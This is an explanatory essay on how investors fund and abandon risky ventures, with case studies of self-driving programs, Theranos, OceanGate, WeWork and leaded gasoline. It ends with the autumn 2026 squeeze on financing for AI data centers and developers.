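On the evening of March 18, 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier, but the software kept changing how it classified her, according to Transport Topics' *NTSB Slams Uber Self-Driving Car Unit’s Safety Culture*. WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* reports that Uber had not designed the system to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The system identified a bicycle moving into the car's path only 1.2 seconds before the crash, too late to brake safely. Uber had also turned off the Volvo's own emergency braking for the tests, according to ISHN's *NTSB report on deadly automated vehicle crash slams Uber for safety lack* (2019). An operator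 sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary, but police found that she was watching a television show.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents, named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising its operators badly and doing too little to stop them from relying on the automation. Arizona's transportation department had not overseen the tests properly. Uber had earlier warnings. Harris reports in *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* that its test cars had 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves in the 18 months before the crash, though most were minor rear-end collisions.

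Uber kept funding ATG for almost 33 months after Herzberg's death, and outside investors also put money in. In 2019 Toyota and the parts maker Denso invested $667 million, and SoftBank's Vision Fund invested $333 million. Debevoise & Plimpton's *Debevoise Advises Toyota as an Investor in Uber’s Advanced Technologies Group* (2020) reports that the deal valued ATG at $7.25 billion.

Several things probably made it easy for Uber to continue its self-driving program. Arizona suspended its tests, but the company could test in other states. ATG was still experimental and earned little, so a pause delayed its work but lost it hardly any income. The NTSB did not announce its findings until November 2019. Most of each fare goes to the driver, and Uber still hoped to save that money, which was its original reason for developing the cars.

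The coronavirus pandemic cut Uber's revenue in 2020, and the company sold ATG as part of an effort to slim down (Associated Press, 2020). On December 7 Uber announced that it would transfer ATG to Aurora, a startup developing self-driving systems, and invest $400 million in Aurora. Chapman and Hull (2020), in *Uber sells self-driving vehicle unit to Aurora*, report that Uber received 26 percent of Aurora, or 40 percent together with ATG's employees and other investors. The deal valued ATG at $4 billion (Silicon Republic, *Uber sells autonomous car division to Aurora Technologies*, 2020), 45 percent less than the year before.

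Uber had in effect paid Aurora to take over ATG. Uber no longer had to cover ATG's costs but would still benefit if the technology succeeded. Aurora acquired ATG's staff and technology and planned to apply them first to heavy trucks.

### Argo AI

Ford announced on October 26, 2022, that it was winding down its investment in Argo, which it owned jointly with Volkswagen. Ford had invested about $3 billion and wrote off $2.7 billion of it, resulting in a net loss of $827 million for the quarter. Lienert and White (2022) contrasted this with GM, which was increasing its spending on Cruise.

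Argo had tried to find new investors and failed, according to DBusiness' *Ford Posts Q3 Loss, Refocuses Capital Spending for Advanced Driving Systems*. Ford's managers had also concluded that making money from driverless cars would take longer and cost more than they had expected. But Ford could have afforded to continue. MarketBeat's *Ford Motor Q3 2022 Earnings Call Transcript* records that it had nearly $50 billion in cash and available credit, and had generated $3.6 billion of free cash flow that quarter.

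The write-off recorded money Ford had already spent, so it took no more of the company's cash, but it required managers to tell shareholders that most of the investment was gone. Ford's managers accepted the loss, although managers who cared mainly about their reputations would have had a reason to keep Argo alive and delay that announcement, as officials may do with a failing public program.

Ford moved the spending to driver-assistance systems, which steer and brake but leave a human responsible for the car. Autocar's *Ford loses $827m after closure of self-driving start-up* reports that Ford expected these systems to meet customer demand sooner. In 2023 Ford set up a subsidiary, Latitude AI, to develop them and staffed it with several hundred former Argo employees.

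### Cruise

Cruise got much further than Argo. In August 2023 a California regulator let it run a paid driverless service at all hours. Within days its cars had blocked emergency crews, stalled at intersections and collided with a fire truck. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) explains that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues driverless permits, at the time could only suspend or revoke them. The DMV considered that too drastic and persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet.

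On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, threw her into the path of a Cruise car and fled. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then moved again and dragged her about 20 feet. When Cruise showed officials a video of the crash, it allegedly paused the recording before the dragging began. The DMV then took away Cruise's driverless permits, and the company never got them back.

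GM announced on December 10, 2024, that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxis. It owned about 90 percent of Cruise and had agreed to buy enough shares from other investors to raise its stake to more than 97 percent (GM, 2024). It planned to merge Cruise's engineers with its own to work on Super Cruise, GM's driver-assistance system, and expected to save more than $1 billion a year.

Estimates of what GM spent on Cruise differ. Reuters' *GM to exit loss-making Cruise robotaxi business* (2024) says GM had invested more than $10 billion since 2016. Silicon UK's *GM Kills Cruise Robotaxi Business, After Funding Is Pulled*, citing GM's filings, puts GM's investment at $2.4 billion and Cruise's operating losses at more than $10 billion, on revenue of less than $500 million. The operating losses are the better measure of the project's cost because they count money regardless of who supplied it.

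### How the accident became a loss for GM

The penalties for the accident were small. Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 fine for lying about the dragging, according to the Associated Press' *GM to retreat from robotaxis* (2024). Ending the program saved GM more than $1 billion a year, which is more than $500,000 every five hours. The lost fares cannot have mattered much either, because Cruise had earned little in eight years.

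The lost permits did much more damage because they delayed any profit Cruise might make. Suppose a robotaxi company needs $1 billion a year for another six years and will then be worth $7 billion. Leaving out interest, its parent would gain $1 billion by continuing. If the company loses its permit after an accident and is delayed by two years, the remaining cost rises to $8 billion and the parent would lose $1 billion. The parent should then stop funding it, even though the cars work as well as before. If a rival also takes half the market during the delay, the company will be worth only $3.5 billion and the parent would lose $4.5 billion.

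GM blamed its decision to abandon Cruise's robotaxi plans on growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the business, and its announcement did not mention the accident. Its chief executive, Mary Barra, told analysts that a robotaxi service needed "quite a bit of capital", as RetailWire's *General Motors Abandons Cruise Robotaxi Plans* (2024) reports. But the accident had made both problems worse, because Cruise had spent 14 months without its California permits while Waymo, its main rival, moved into more cities.

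The pedestrian's injuries were an external harm that affected GM's decision mostly through the regulator's response, which came after Cruise had withheld part of what happened. If Cruise had shown the whole video, it might have kept its permits, and GM might have continued for longer. This is uncertain, because Cruise was losing a great deal of money before the accident, and Ford had already given up on Argo without one.

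### Separating the causes

| | Uber ATG | Argo AI | Cruise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | Uber | Ford and Volkswagen | GM |
| Money | $1 billion from outside investors in 2019, plus Uber's own spending | About $3 billion from Ford, plus Volkswagen's share | More than $10 billion in operating losses |
| Serious accident | Pedestrian killed, March 2018 | None comparable | Pedestrian dragged, October 2023 |
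| End | Transferred to Aurora, December 2020 | Closed, October 2022 | Funding ended, December 2024 |
| Time from accident to end | 33 months | | 14 months |
| Staff and technology | Aurora, for trucks first | Ford's driver assistance | GM's driver assistance |

All three ventures had high costs and distant revenue, which were enough to end the project at Argo. An accident did not end Uber's project, and the company found new investors the following year. An accident probably did more damage to Cruise because its commercial service depended on permits from California, which could set the business back by years. Uber was only testing, and could do that elsewhere.

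Investors were more optimistic about driverless cars in 2019 than in 2024, by which time they had seen Argo close and Waymo pull ahead. Uber might have given up more quickly after its accident if it had happened five years later.

### Waymo

Waymo began in 2009 as a project inside Google and now belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. It opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, after 11 years of work. Alphabet kept funding Waymo while the other parent companies withdrew from their projects. GM stopped funding Cruise after eight years.

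By November 2026 Waymo had 4,488 cars and provided more than half a million rides a week. It operated in 13 areas of the United States and had used freeways in five of them, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

Waymo's cars have a good safety record on city streets. By June 2026 they had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo calculates that they had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, a reduction of 82 percent. That is 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. If the figures are right, closing Waymo would have increased external harm, because people would have driven many of those miles themselves.

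Waymo has an interest in these results, but an independent study found much the same. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, examined crashes between 2021 and 2024. Companies had to report even minor scrapes by driverless cars in those years, whereas human drivers often don't report them, so the institute counted only crashes that a person would probably have reported to the police. It found that Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers and 81 percent fewer crashes with injuries. The overall reduction was 76 percent in Phoenix but 35 percent in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 4 percent higher than that of human drivers, though it had driven few miles there.

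These comparisons are weaker evidence about freeways, where Waymo has had the most trouble. The human crash rates Waymo uses as a benchmark exclude freeways, and it began offering freeway rides in California only in November 2025. In May 2026 it stopped freeway rides nationwide after its cars drove into construction zones. ABC7 News' *Waymo recalls nearly 3,900 robotaxis to fix freeway work zones glitch* reports that the recall followed at least 13 such incidents. Waymo began gradually resuming the rides in late July.

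Despite the fix, Waymo's cars entered closed lanes eight more times between October 1 and November 6, and three times on November 9. In another incident, a car drove onto the shoulder to try to pass police who were deliberately slowing traffic. On November 11 the DMV called Waymo's freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety" and banned its cars from the state's freeways. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Waymo then suspended freeway rides everywhere, and that none of the recent incidents had caused a collision or an injury.

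Later that month Waymo issued two recalls, each covering its whole fleet. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and the other concerned cars that did not stay stopped when police signaled by hand. According to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, Waymo had fixed the police-signal problem with new software by November 30 but was still working on the freeway problem and keeping its cars off freeways in the meantime.

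California could ban Waymo from freeways without closing its whole service because the DMV had changed its rules in April 2026. The DMV can now reduce a company's fleet or hours, or exclude it from certain places and types of road. In 2023 it had to choose between asking Cruise to cut back voluntarily and taking away its permit. The new rules make it easier to act early, since officials no longer have to shut a company down to stop one dangerous activity. Investors are also less likely to pull out, because Waymo can still earn money on city streets while it works on the freeway problem.

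### Did the exits remove the dangerous companies?

Investors did not decide which of these companies to keep funding by how dangerous they were. They closed Argo, which had no comparable accident, and put another $1 billion into ATG after one of its cars had killed someone. Cruise is the only case in which an accident clearly contributed to the exit, but nobody can tell whether its cars were more dangerous per mile than Waymo's. IIHS counted 50 Cruise crashes serious enough for a person to report, but could not calculate a rate because Cruise did not provide its mileage.

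Uber was short of money when it left the industry in 2020, but Ford was not when it left in 2022. Ford and GM were unwilling to keep funding a business that might take many more years to make a profit. Alphabet was willing, which may have helped Waymo's safety as well as its survival, because a developer with long-term funding can test for longer before it carries passengers. Waymo's good safety record is therefore poor evidence that investors backed it because it was safe.

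Fewer companies were left developing driverless cars, but use of the cars did not slow down. The number of companies with permits to test them in California fell from a peak of 58 to 36 by June 2026. The Assembly's paper that month described Waymo as the only company with a permit for commercial driverless service. Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles without a driver between 2021 and 2024, and more than 200 million in the next 18 months. More competitors might have spread the technology even faster or made rides cheaper.

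Concentration also changes the risk, because Waymo's cars share much of their software and a single mistake can affect thousands of them at once, as both November recalls show. But the company can also correct a mistake in every car with one update. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that constant software changes make past safety figures an uncertain guide to how the cars drive now.

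The exits also moved engineers from driverless cars to driver assistance, which is dangerous in other ways. By the end of 2024, GM offered Super Cruise on more than 20 models, and customers were driving over 10 million miles a month with it. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel but must keep watching the road. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety warns that people find this monotonous, lose concentration and trust the system too much. Uber's operator in Tempe had the same task and was looking at her phone before the crash.

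## When investors keep paying: Theranos, OceanGate and WeWork

Investors do not always leave a failing venture as readily as Ford and GM, which stopped paying for driverless cars when profits looked too distant. Investors backed the blood-testing company Theranos until a newspaper exposed it. The Japanese investment group SoftBank rescued the office-rental company WeWork after stock market investors had rejected it. OceanGate, which took paying passengers to the wreck of the Titanic, was so short of money that it asked employees to defer their pay, yet it kept diving until its submersible imploded with five people on board. Theranos and OceanGate were both failing and dangerous, while WeWork posed no comparable danger.

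### Theranos

Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos in 2003 and promised a portable machine that could run a full range of blood tests on a few drops from a finger. She and the company's president, Ramesh Balwani, raised more than $700 million between 2013 and 2015, according to BioSpace's *Theranos’ Elizabeth Holmes Charged with Fraud*. Axios' *SEC charges Theranos CEO Elizabeth Holmes with "massive fraud"* (2018) reports that private investors valued the company at $9 billion.

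In March 2018 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American investment markets, charged Theranos executives Elizabeth Holmes and Ramesh "Sunny" Balwani with fraud. The SEC's *Elizabeth Holmes, et al. and Ramesh "Sunny" Balwani* (2018) alleges that Theranos's machine could do only a few kinds of test, so the company ran the vast majority of patients' tests on other manufacturers' equipment, some of which it had modified. It also alleges that Theranos falsely claimed the American military used its machines in Afghanistan, and told investors it would take in more than $100 million in 2014, about a thousand times its actual revenue. Holmes settled without admitting or denying the charges, but in 2022 juries convicted both executives of defrauding investors.

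Patients had been buying Theranos tests at Walgreens pharmacies since 2013. In 2016 the company voided all the results its own machines had produced in 2014 and 2015. At Holmes's trial, one patient testified that a Theranos test had wrongly indicated she was miscarrying.

Theranos raised much of its money from wealthy families rather than from firms that specialize in medical companies. Lisa Peterson, who handled a $100 million investment for the DeVos family, testified that she had not visited a Theranos testing site at Walgreens. She worried that Holmes would shut the family out if it asked too many questions. Holmes admitted at the trial that she had added the logo of the drug company Pfizer to a favorable report that Theranos had written itself. Investors could have discovered this by calling Pfizer.

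Staged financing works only if investors can see the result of each test. If the company can fake a pass, the investor in Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf's example is again paying $11 million for a 1 percent chance of $1 billion, and loses an average of $1 million plus the cost of the test.

Employees, a journalist and regulators stopped Theranos. Former employees, including Tyler Shultz and Erika Cheung, talked to John Carreyrou of the Wall Street Journal. His first article, in October 2015, revealed that Theranos was running some of its tests on competitors' machines, as Fortune (2018) recounts. Cheung also wrote to the federal agency that oversees laboratories. Its inspectors found that the company's California laboratory was putting patients in immediate danger, and in July 2016 the agency revoked the laboratory's certificate. Theranos closed its remaining laboratories that October.

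Even then, the company could raise money. In December 2017 the investment firm Fortress agreed to lend it up to $100 million, secured by Theranos's patents. Theranos did not dissolve until September 2018, almost two years after regulators had ended the danger to patients.

### OceanGate

Stockton Rush co-founded OceanGate in 2009 and ran it until he died in its submersible, Titan. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025) traces the design to his wish to cut costs. He thought transport was the largest expense in the business, so he wanted a light carbon-fiber hull. He also made it cylindrical so that it could hold five people. Submersibles that go below 1,000 meters normally have spherical hulls, which spread the pressure evenly, and the wreck of the Titanic lies at about 3,800 meters.

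Rush received many warnings:

- In 2013 Boeing studied the idea for OceanGate. Its design had a hull 7 inches thick, but OceanGate built Titan's final hull 5 inches thick. Boeing also recommended scanning the hull for hidden defects, and the Coast Guard found no evidence that OceanGate had done so.
- In 2018 OceanGate dismissed its director of marine operations, David Lochridge, after he raised safety concerns. He complained to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the federal workplace safety agency, which did not investigate in time. The Coast Guard thinks early action might have led OceanGate to follow the rules or give up its Titanic plans.
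- In April 2019 an experienced submersible operator heard loud cracking during a test dive and told Rush that the hull might fail catastrophically. The next month, staff found a large crack. OceanGate dismissed the engineering director who had refused to approve the hull, and later replaced the hull.
- In 2022 sensors on the new hull recorded a lasting change in how it deformed under pressure. OceanGate did not properly analyze the data.

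Investors had paid for the first hull through a separate company, which agreed in January 2017 to buy it for $5 million: $3 million at signing, $1 million when the hull was complete and $1 million after a successful dive to at least 2,500 meters. The payment schedule resembled staged financing, but the last milestone could show only that the hull would survive one deep dive. The danger was that repeated dives would weaken it, and OceanGate never did the tests needed to estimate how many it could withstand.

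Passengers supplied much of the rest. The price of a Titanic dive rose from about $105,000 in 2021 to $250,000 in 2022. OceanGate spent the fares on running costs as soon as they arrived. If it cancelled a dive, it gave passengers credit for another one instead of a refund, according to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Submersible Implosion and Loss of Life* (2026). Each cancellation therefore left the company owing a dive it had set aside no money for. Phil Brooks, its last engineering director, testified that managers overruled him when he suggested postponing a trip because of severe weather. "They had people that paid and they had to go through with it," he said, gCaptain reports.

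By the end of the 2022 season OceanGate could not afford to ship Titan home to Washington State, so it left the submersible outdoors in Newfoundland for more than six months, through freezing rain and snow. A supplier offered to wrap it for 1,750 Canadian dollars, but OceanGate never accepted. Brooks wanted to bring Titan back and look inside the hull for cracks, but the company told him that shipping would cost too much. He left in early 2023, and Rush did not replace him. An earlier holder of his job had blocked the 2019 expedition by refusing to approve a hull.

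For 2023, OceanGate hired a cheaper support ship that had no room for Titan on deck and had to tow it. This made it almost impossible to inspect Titan at sea. On the second-to-last dive, waves repeatedly slammed Titan against its launch platform, and the Coast Guard found no record that anyone inspected it afterwards. On June 18, 2023, the hull imploded at a depth of about 3,300 meters, killing Rush and the four others on board.

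The Coast Guard listed financial pressure among the causes. It found that OceanGate needed Titan to appear fully operational to keep raising money, and that this affected several decisions in 2023. Its main finding was that OceanGate had designed and tested the hull inadequately, years before the worst of the cash shortage. Investigators could not identify exactly where the hull failed, so nobody can say how much the winter outdoors contributed. But the cash shortage clearly removed several chances to find the damage.

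OceanGate shows a weakness in relying on investors to end dangerous projects. A company running out of money may cut inspections, maintenance and experienced staff, so it can be most dangerous just before it closes. Rush prolonged this period by advancing OceanGate $1.85 million between June 2022 and May 2023.

Titan's passengers had accepted some risk, unlike Theranos's patients, who expected an ordinary blood test. The passengers signed waivers that called Titan experimental and mentioned death. But they could not properly judge a risk that OceanGate was hiding from them. Rush told worried passengers that Titan was basically "indestructible", and when the company cancelled its 2019 expedition, it blamed problems with the support ship and did not mention the crack.

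### WeWork

WeWork leased offices for long periods, renovated them and rented them out for shorter ones. SoftBank invested $3 billion in November 2018 and another $2 billion in January 2019, which valued the company at $47 billion, according to The Race to the Bottom. SoftBank's chief executive, Masayoshi Son, had overridden his deputies' objections (Lee, 2023).

In August 2019 WeWork applied to sell shares to the public. It hoped to raise $4 billion, which would also have released a $6 billion bank loan. The application revealed heavy losses and conflicts of interest involving its founder, Adam Neumann, and investors refused to pay anything like the earlier price. WeWork removed Neumann as chief executive and withdrew the offer. Dawn's *How SoftBank made WeWork an offer it had to accept* (2019) reports that by October the company was weeks from running out of money.

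SoftBank then provided a $9.5 billion rescue package and took about 80 percent of WeWork. The company filed for bankruptcy in November 2023. By then SoftBank had lost an estimated $11.5 billion on its shares and could lose another $2.2 billion it had lent (The Japan Times, 2023). WeWork left bankruptcy in 2024 as a smaller company under new owners.

The pandemic emptied offices a few months after SoftBank rescued WeWork, so the loss does not prove that the rescue was a mistake at the time. But Son does not seem to have treated the rescue as a fresh decision. He later told shareholders, "I fell in love with WeWork", and said that some of his directors had warned him his faith was misguided, according to Bloomberg Law's *WeWork Saga Cost Masayoshi Son $11.5 Billion and His Credibility*.

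Stock market investors had judged WeWork correctly within weeks of seeing its accounts, but they could not close the company while one rich backer was willing to fund it. A national government can likewise keep funding a project that every bank has refused. Most of the money lost at WeWork was SoftBank's own, though, so the public had little reason to intervene.

### Why investors stay

Isin Guler, then at the University of North Carolina, studied whether venture capitalists end bad investments as readily as the theory of staged financing implies. Guler's *Throwing good money after bad? Political and institutional influences* (2007) combines a qualitative study of how venture firms decide with a statistical analysis of American venture investments between 1989 and 2004. Firms were less likely to end an investment the more rounds they had taken part in, even though the expected returns fell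 from round to round.

Investors might have good reason to drop fewer companies at the fifth round, since those companies have survived four earlier decisions. Later rounds are also usually less risky, which could justify accepting a lower return. But Guler also found other pressures to keep investing, including politics inside the venture firms and the expectations of co-investors and of the institutions whose money the firms invest. A partner who has defended a company to colleagues for years loses standing by giving up on it. The management scholar Rita McGrath, summarizing the study in Thought Sparks, adds reluctance to admit defeat and too much attention to sunk costs. Ross and Staw described much the same pressures at the Shoreham nuclear plant.

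Failure is also hard to recognize. A companion study, *An Empirical Examination of Management of Real Options* (Guler, 2007), found that a venture firm's experience and its distance from a company helped explain how the firm handled unsuccessful companies, but not successful ones. Guler concluded that signs of progress are fairly easy to read, whereas signs of failure are ambiguous.

Investors with a reputation for leaving can lose future deals. The venture capitalist Fred Wilson admits in AVC's *MBA Mondays Reblog* (2015) that most of the investments his firm made to protect earlier ones were marginal or "outright bad". But he points out that venture capital is a small world, and founders may avoid an investor who rarely supports a company a second time.

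Valuations give investors another reason to continue. Suppose a fund pays $100 million for a tenth of a company. If somebody later invests at a valuation of $4 billion, the fund can report that its stake is worth about $400 million, although it has received no cash. If nobody invests and the company closes, the fund must report a loss of $100 million. By adding $50 million to keep the company open, the fund can postpone reporting that loss and preserve the chance of a better result. Founders and existing investors therefore have reason to avoid any discovery that would deter new investors.

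Founders can also keep control after investors lose confidence in them. Holmes held special shares that gave her a majority of the votes at Theranos until the SEC made her give them up in 2018. At OceanGate, Rush controlled most of what the board of directors learned. Neumann had most of the votes at WeWork too, but he stepped down when the company urgently needed cash. Investors can overcome a founder's voting power by refusing to provide more money, but only when the company is about to run out. Theranos's investors lacked this leverage because the company had raised enough to operate for years.

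### Gambling with other people's losses

Limited liability means that shareholders can lose what they have invested but do not have to pay the company's debts. This encourages people to invest in companies they do not manage, but it also gives the owners of a nearly bankrupt company a reason to take bets that are bad for everyone else. Economists call this gambling for recovery, or gambling for resurrection, and often illustrate it with the American savings banks that made reckless loans in the 1980s after becoming insolvent.

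Suppose a company has $10 million left and owes lenders $10 million. If it closes now, the lenders get all their money back and the owners get nothing. It could instead spend the $10 million on one more year of operation. The extra year has a 20 percent chance of leaving the company worth $30 million, a 70 percent chance of leaving it worth nothing, and a 10 percent chance of causing an accident that destroys the company and does $50 million of damage to other people.

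| | Chance | Owners get | Lenders get | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 20% | $20 million | $10 million | None |
| Failure | 70% | Nothing | Nothing | None |
| Accident | 10% | Nothing | Nothing | $50 million |
| **Average if it continues** | | **$4 million** | **$2 million** | **$5 million** |
| **If it closes now** | | **Nothing** | **$10 million** | **None** |

The owners gain $4 million on average by continuing, so they continue. The lenders lose $8 million on average, and other people suffer $5 million of harm and can't collect anything for it. Altogether, continuing makes society $9 million worse off. If the owners had to pay every debt and claim themselves, they would bear that whole loss and close the company.

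Lawyers call the unpaid harm in this example the "judgment proof" problem, because a court judgment is worthless against a company that cannot pay it. The economist Steven Shavell showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that people who could not pay for all the harm they might cause have too little reason to be careful. They also have too little reason to buy liability insurance, since it would partly cover harm they would never have to pay for. Governments can respond by requiring dangerous businesses to hold insurance or a minimum amount of capital.

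OceanGate had few assets for victims to claim. The National Transportation Safety Board (2025) cites a customs declaration that valued Titan and its launch platform together at about $4.2 million, and the implosion destroyed Titan. One victim's family sued for $50 million, according to the Salina Post (2025). OceanGate has since closed, and the Coast Guard did not pursue civil penalties because such penalties are meant to make a company comply in future. Compulsory insurance might have helped before the accident, since an insurer would probably have asked for the independent certification that Titan lacked.

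Limited liability helps explain why OceanGate's other investors had little financial reason to question Rush, since an accident could cost them no more than an ordinary bankruptcy. It explains Rush's own choices less well, because he invested his own money and also risked his life by piloting the submersible. The Coast Guard thought he was overconfident in the hull.

### Hazards that make money

Theranos and OceanGate would eventually have run out of money even if they had harmed nobody. Investors in a dangerous but profitable product have no such financial reason to leave, which is why leaded gasoline stayed on sale for decades.

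In 1921 researchers at General Motors discovered that tetraethyl lead stopped engines from knocking, which happens when fuel ignites at the wrong moment. Alcohol also worked, but the lead additive was cheap, needed only in tiny amounts, and covered by patents. GM and Standard Oil of New Jersey formed the Ethyl company in 1924 to sell it. That October the compound poisoned workers at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey, killing five. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, warned that exhaust fumes would slowly poison the public as well.

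Ethyl suspended sales in 1925 while a committee appointed by the US Surgeon General investigated. The committee found no good grounds for a ban but recommended further study. Sales resumed in 1926, and within about ten years most American gasoline contained lead. Investors had no financial reason to object. Lenders were still willing to finance the business almost 40 years after the deaths in New Jersey. In 1962 Albemarle Paper, a much smaller company, borrowed $200 million to buy Ethyl.

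Ethyl was not judgment proof, since it had plenty of money to pay damages for some of the harm. But lead from millions of cars mixed in the air and harmed children's brains gradually, so a family could hardly prove that one company's product had caused a particular child's difficulties at school. The harm therefore had little effect on Ethyl's profits.

Regulation ended the business. In the 1970s the Environmental Protection Agency required gas stations to offer unleaded fuel, partly because lead ruined the catalytic converters that carmakers were fitting to reduce other pollution. The agency also began limiting the lead in ordinary gasoline. James Pirkle and colleagues, in *The Decline in Blood Lead Levels in the United States* (1994), found that the average amount of lead in Americans' blood fell by 78 percent between the late 1970s and about 1990. They attributed most of the fall to the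 removal of lead from gasoline and food-can solder. The United States banned leaded gasoline for road vehicles in 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

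## The AI financing squeeze of autumn 2026

Investors stayed with leaded gasoline because it was profitable, but in autumn 2026 many began to doubt that AI would earn back what companies were spending on it. Sales of AI bonds dropped in September, the shares and bonds of data center builders fell in October, and OpenAI lowered the amount it hoped to raise. These months are a test of whether scarce capital slows frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Borrowing became very expensive for weaker companies, and some data centers fell behind schedule. But Anthropic and OpenAI kept producing better models, and Anthropic's stock market listing in November raised more money than any previous listing.

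### Who pays

Hyperscalers are large cloud or internet companies, such as Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, that build their own data centers. They used to pay for most of this with cash from their other businesses, as Alphabet has done for Waymo. EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) reports that, in the Federal Reserve's view, strong cash flows had limited their need to borrow until 2026. In the first nine months of that year, these four companies sold about $132 billion of highly rated bonds, roughly 25 times as much as a year earlier. That figure comes from a Morgan Stanley report summarized in 高's *9月AI债发行突然“踩刹车”，大摩判断：四季度或卷土重来*.

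Neoclouds are newer companies that borrow to build data centers and rent them to AI developers. One of them, CoreWeave, grew from three data centers to 51 in four years and owes about $50 billion, according to *Shares of Oracle, neoclouds drop on CoreWeave debt concerns* (Deutscher, 2026). It signs leases of 15 years or more but rents out the capacity for shorter periods. Some investors therefore compare it to WeWork, though CoreWeave rejects the comparison, according to New York Times reporting cited in *AI* (Parekh, 2026).

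AI developers sell shares privately in large funding rounds, partly to their own suppliers. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion of new investment in February: $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and SoftBank. Amazon and Nvidia also supply OpenAI with computing power, so some of their investment can return to them as sales. The Bank of England has warned that such circular deals make it hard to see who would bear the losses if AI fell short of expectations.

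Customers pay a growing share of AI companies' costs. Anthropic took in nearly $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Investors Turn on Data Center Builders* (Weber, Sriram and Renbarger, 2026). *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) estimates that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the same quarter. That left about $7 billion for salaries and everything else.

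Companies have also promised money they have not yet spent. The Federal Reserve counted more than $1 trillion in leases that had not begun, and more than $2 trillion in guarantees and other contract commitments. A hyperscaler that stopped building would still owe rent on data centers it no longer wanted, a termination cost that shareholders in an ordinary startup hardly face.

### From September to November

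Morgan Stanley counted $113 billion of new AI debt worldwide in June and $23 billion in September, a fall of about 80 percent. AI companies sold no highly rated bonds in the American market in September. But June was the peak of the year, and borrowing had been lower in an earlier month than it was in September. By the end of September, companies had borrowed $466 billion for AI in 2026, more than twice the total for all of 2025.

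The bank called September a pause and denied that capital was short. It thought borrowing had slowed because companies had done much of it early, new data centers faced political and regulatory resistance, and higher interest rates were forcing some projects to renegotiate. Only the third reason concerns what lenders would accept rather than how much companies wanted to borrow.

Investors had plenty of money to lend but had become choosier about AI. Reuters' *Corporate bond buyers get picky with flood of AI debt* (2026) found that they were bidding eagerly for the bonds of banks and industrial companies but were cautious about those of AI companies. Total corporate bond sales had set a record by late October, according to *AI Is Pushing Corporate Bond Sales to an All-Time Record* (Ehsan, 2026). Higher interest rates cannot fully explain the caution about AI, because they affect every borrower.

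Oracle, which has borrowed heavily to build data centers for OpenAI, was among the first companies hurt. In July the credit rating agency S&P Global cut Oracle to the lowest investment-grade rating. In September banks were trying to sell on a loan of about $18 billion for an Oracle data center project in New Mexico, and traders quoted it at 89 to 91 cents on the dollar (吳 2026, *AI債務市場急凍*). Selling the whole loan at those prices would have cost the banks $1.6 billion to $2 billion. Buyers worried about Oracle's debts, construction delays and the site's electricity supply.

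On October 13 the venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya posted a chart showing that the yield on $1.25 billion of CoreWeave's bonds had briefly passed 15 percent. A bond's yield rises when its price falls. For example, a bond that pays $9 a year yields 9 percent to someone who buys it for $100, but 15 percent to someone who buys it for $60. The next day CoreWeave's shares fell by more than 15 percent and Oracle's by almost 9 percent.

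The higher yield indicated what CoreWeave might have to pay on new borrowing, though its payments on existing bonds did not change. Weber and his coauthors think that the company's business works only if it can borrow at about 6 percent. A new $10 billion loan at 15 percent would cost $900 million a year more in interest than one at 6 percent. CoreWeave's chief executive called the market irrational and said that the company's contracts, worth $104 billion in June, would more than cover its debts.

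At the end of October the doubts spread to much stronger companies. *AI boom hits a wall on Wall Street* (Ma, 2026) reports that Alphabet's shares fell about 12 percent on October 29, their worst day ever, after the company announced a larger cash deficit and more spending to come. The next day S&P changed its outlook on Meta from stable to negative. It kept Meta's high AA- rating but doubted that Meta could earn as much from its AI investments as its rivals, which rent computing power to other companies. Meta disagreed with the assessment.

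OpenAI cut its funding target the same week, according to unnamed sources who spoke to the Financial Times. The expected valuation also fell, from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion. 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026), citing CNBC, reports that OpenAI had raised $15 billion at the lower valuation by November 12. This was half the original target of $30 billion, but investors still valued the company well above the $840 billion implied by February's deal.

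Anthropic had meanwhile filed to go public. According to Ma, its October 26 filing showed that its cash flow had turned positive in the first half of 2026. Anthropic may still not have made a profit, because a company can collect cash before it records all the costs of earning it. Revenue growth had slowed from about 100 percent between the first and second quarters to 46 percent between the second and third. Anthropic had hoped for a valuation of $2 trillion, but Reuters reported in mid-October that some investors were discussing $1.5 trillion.

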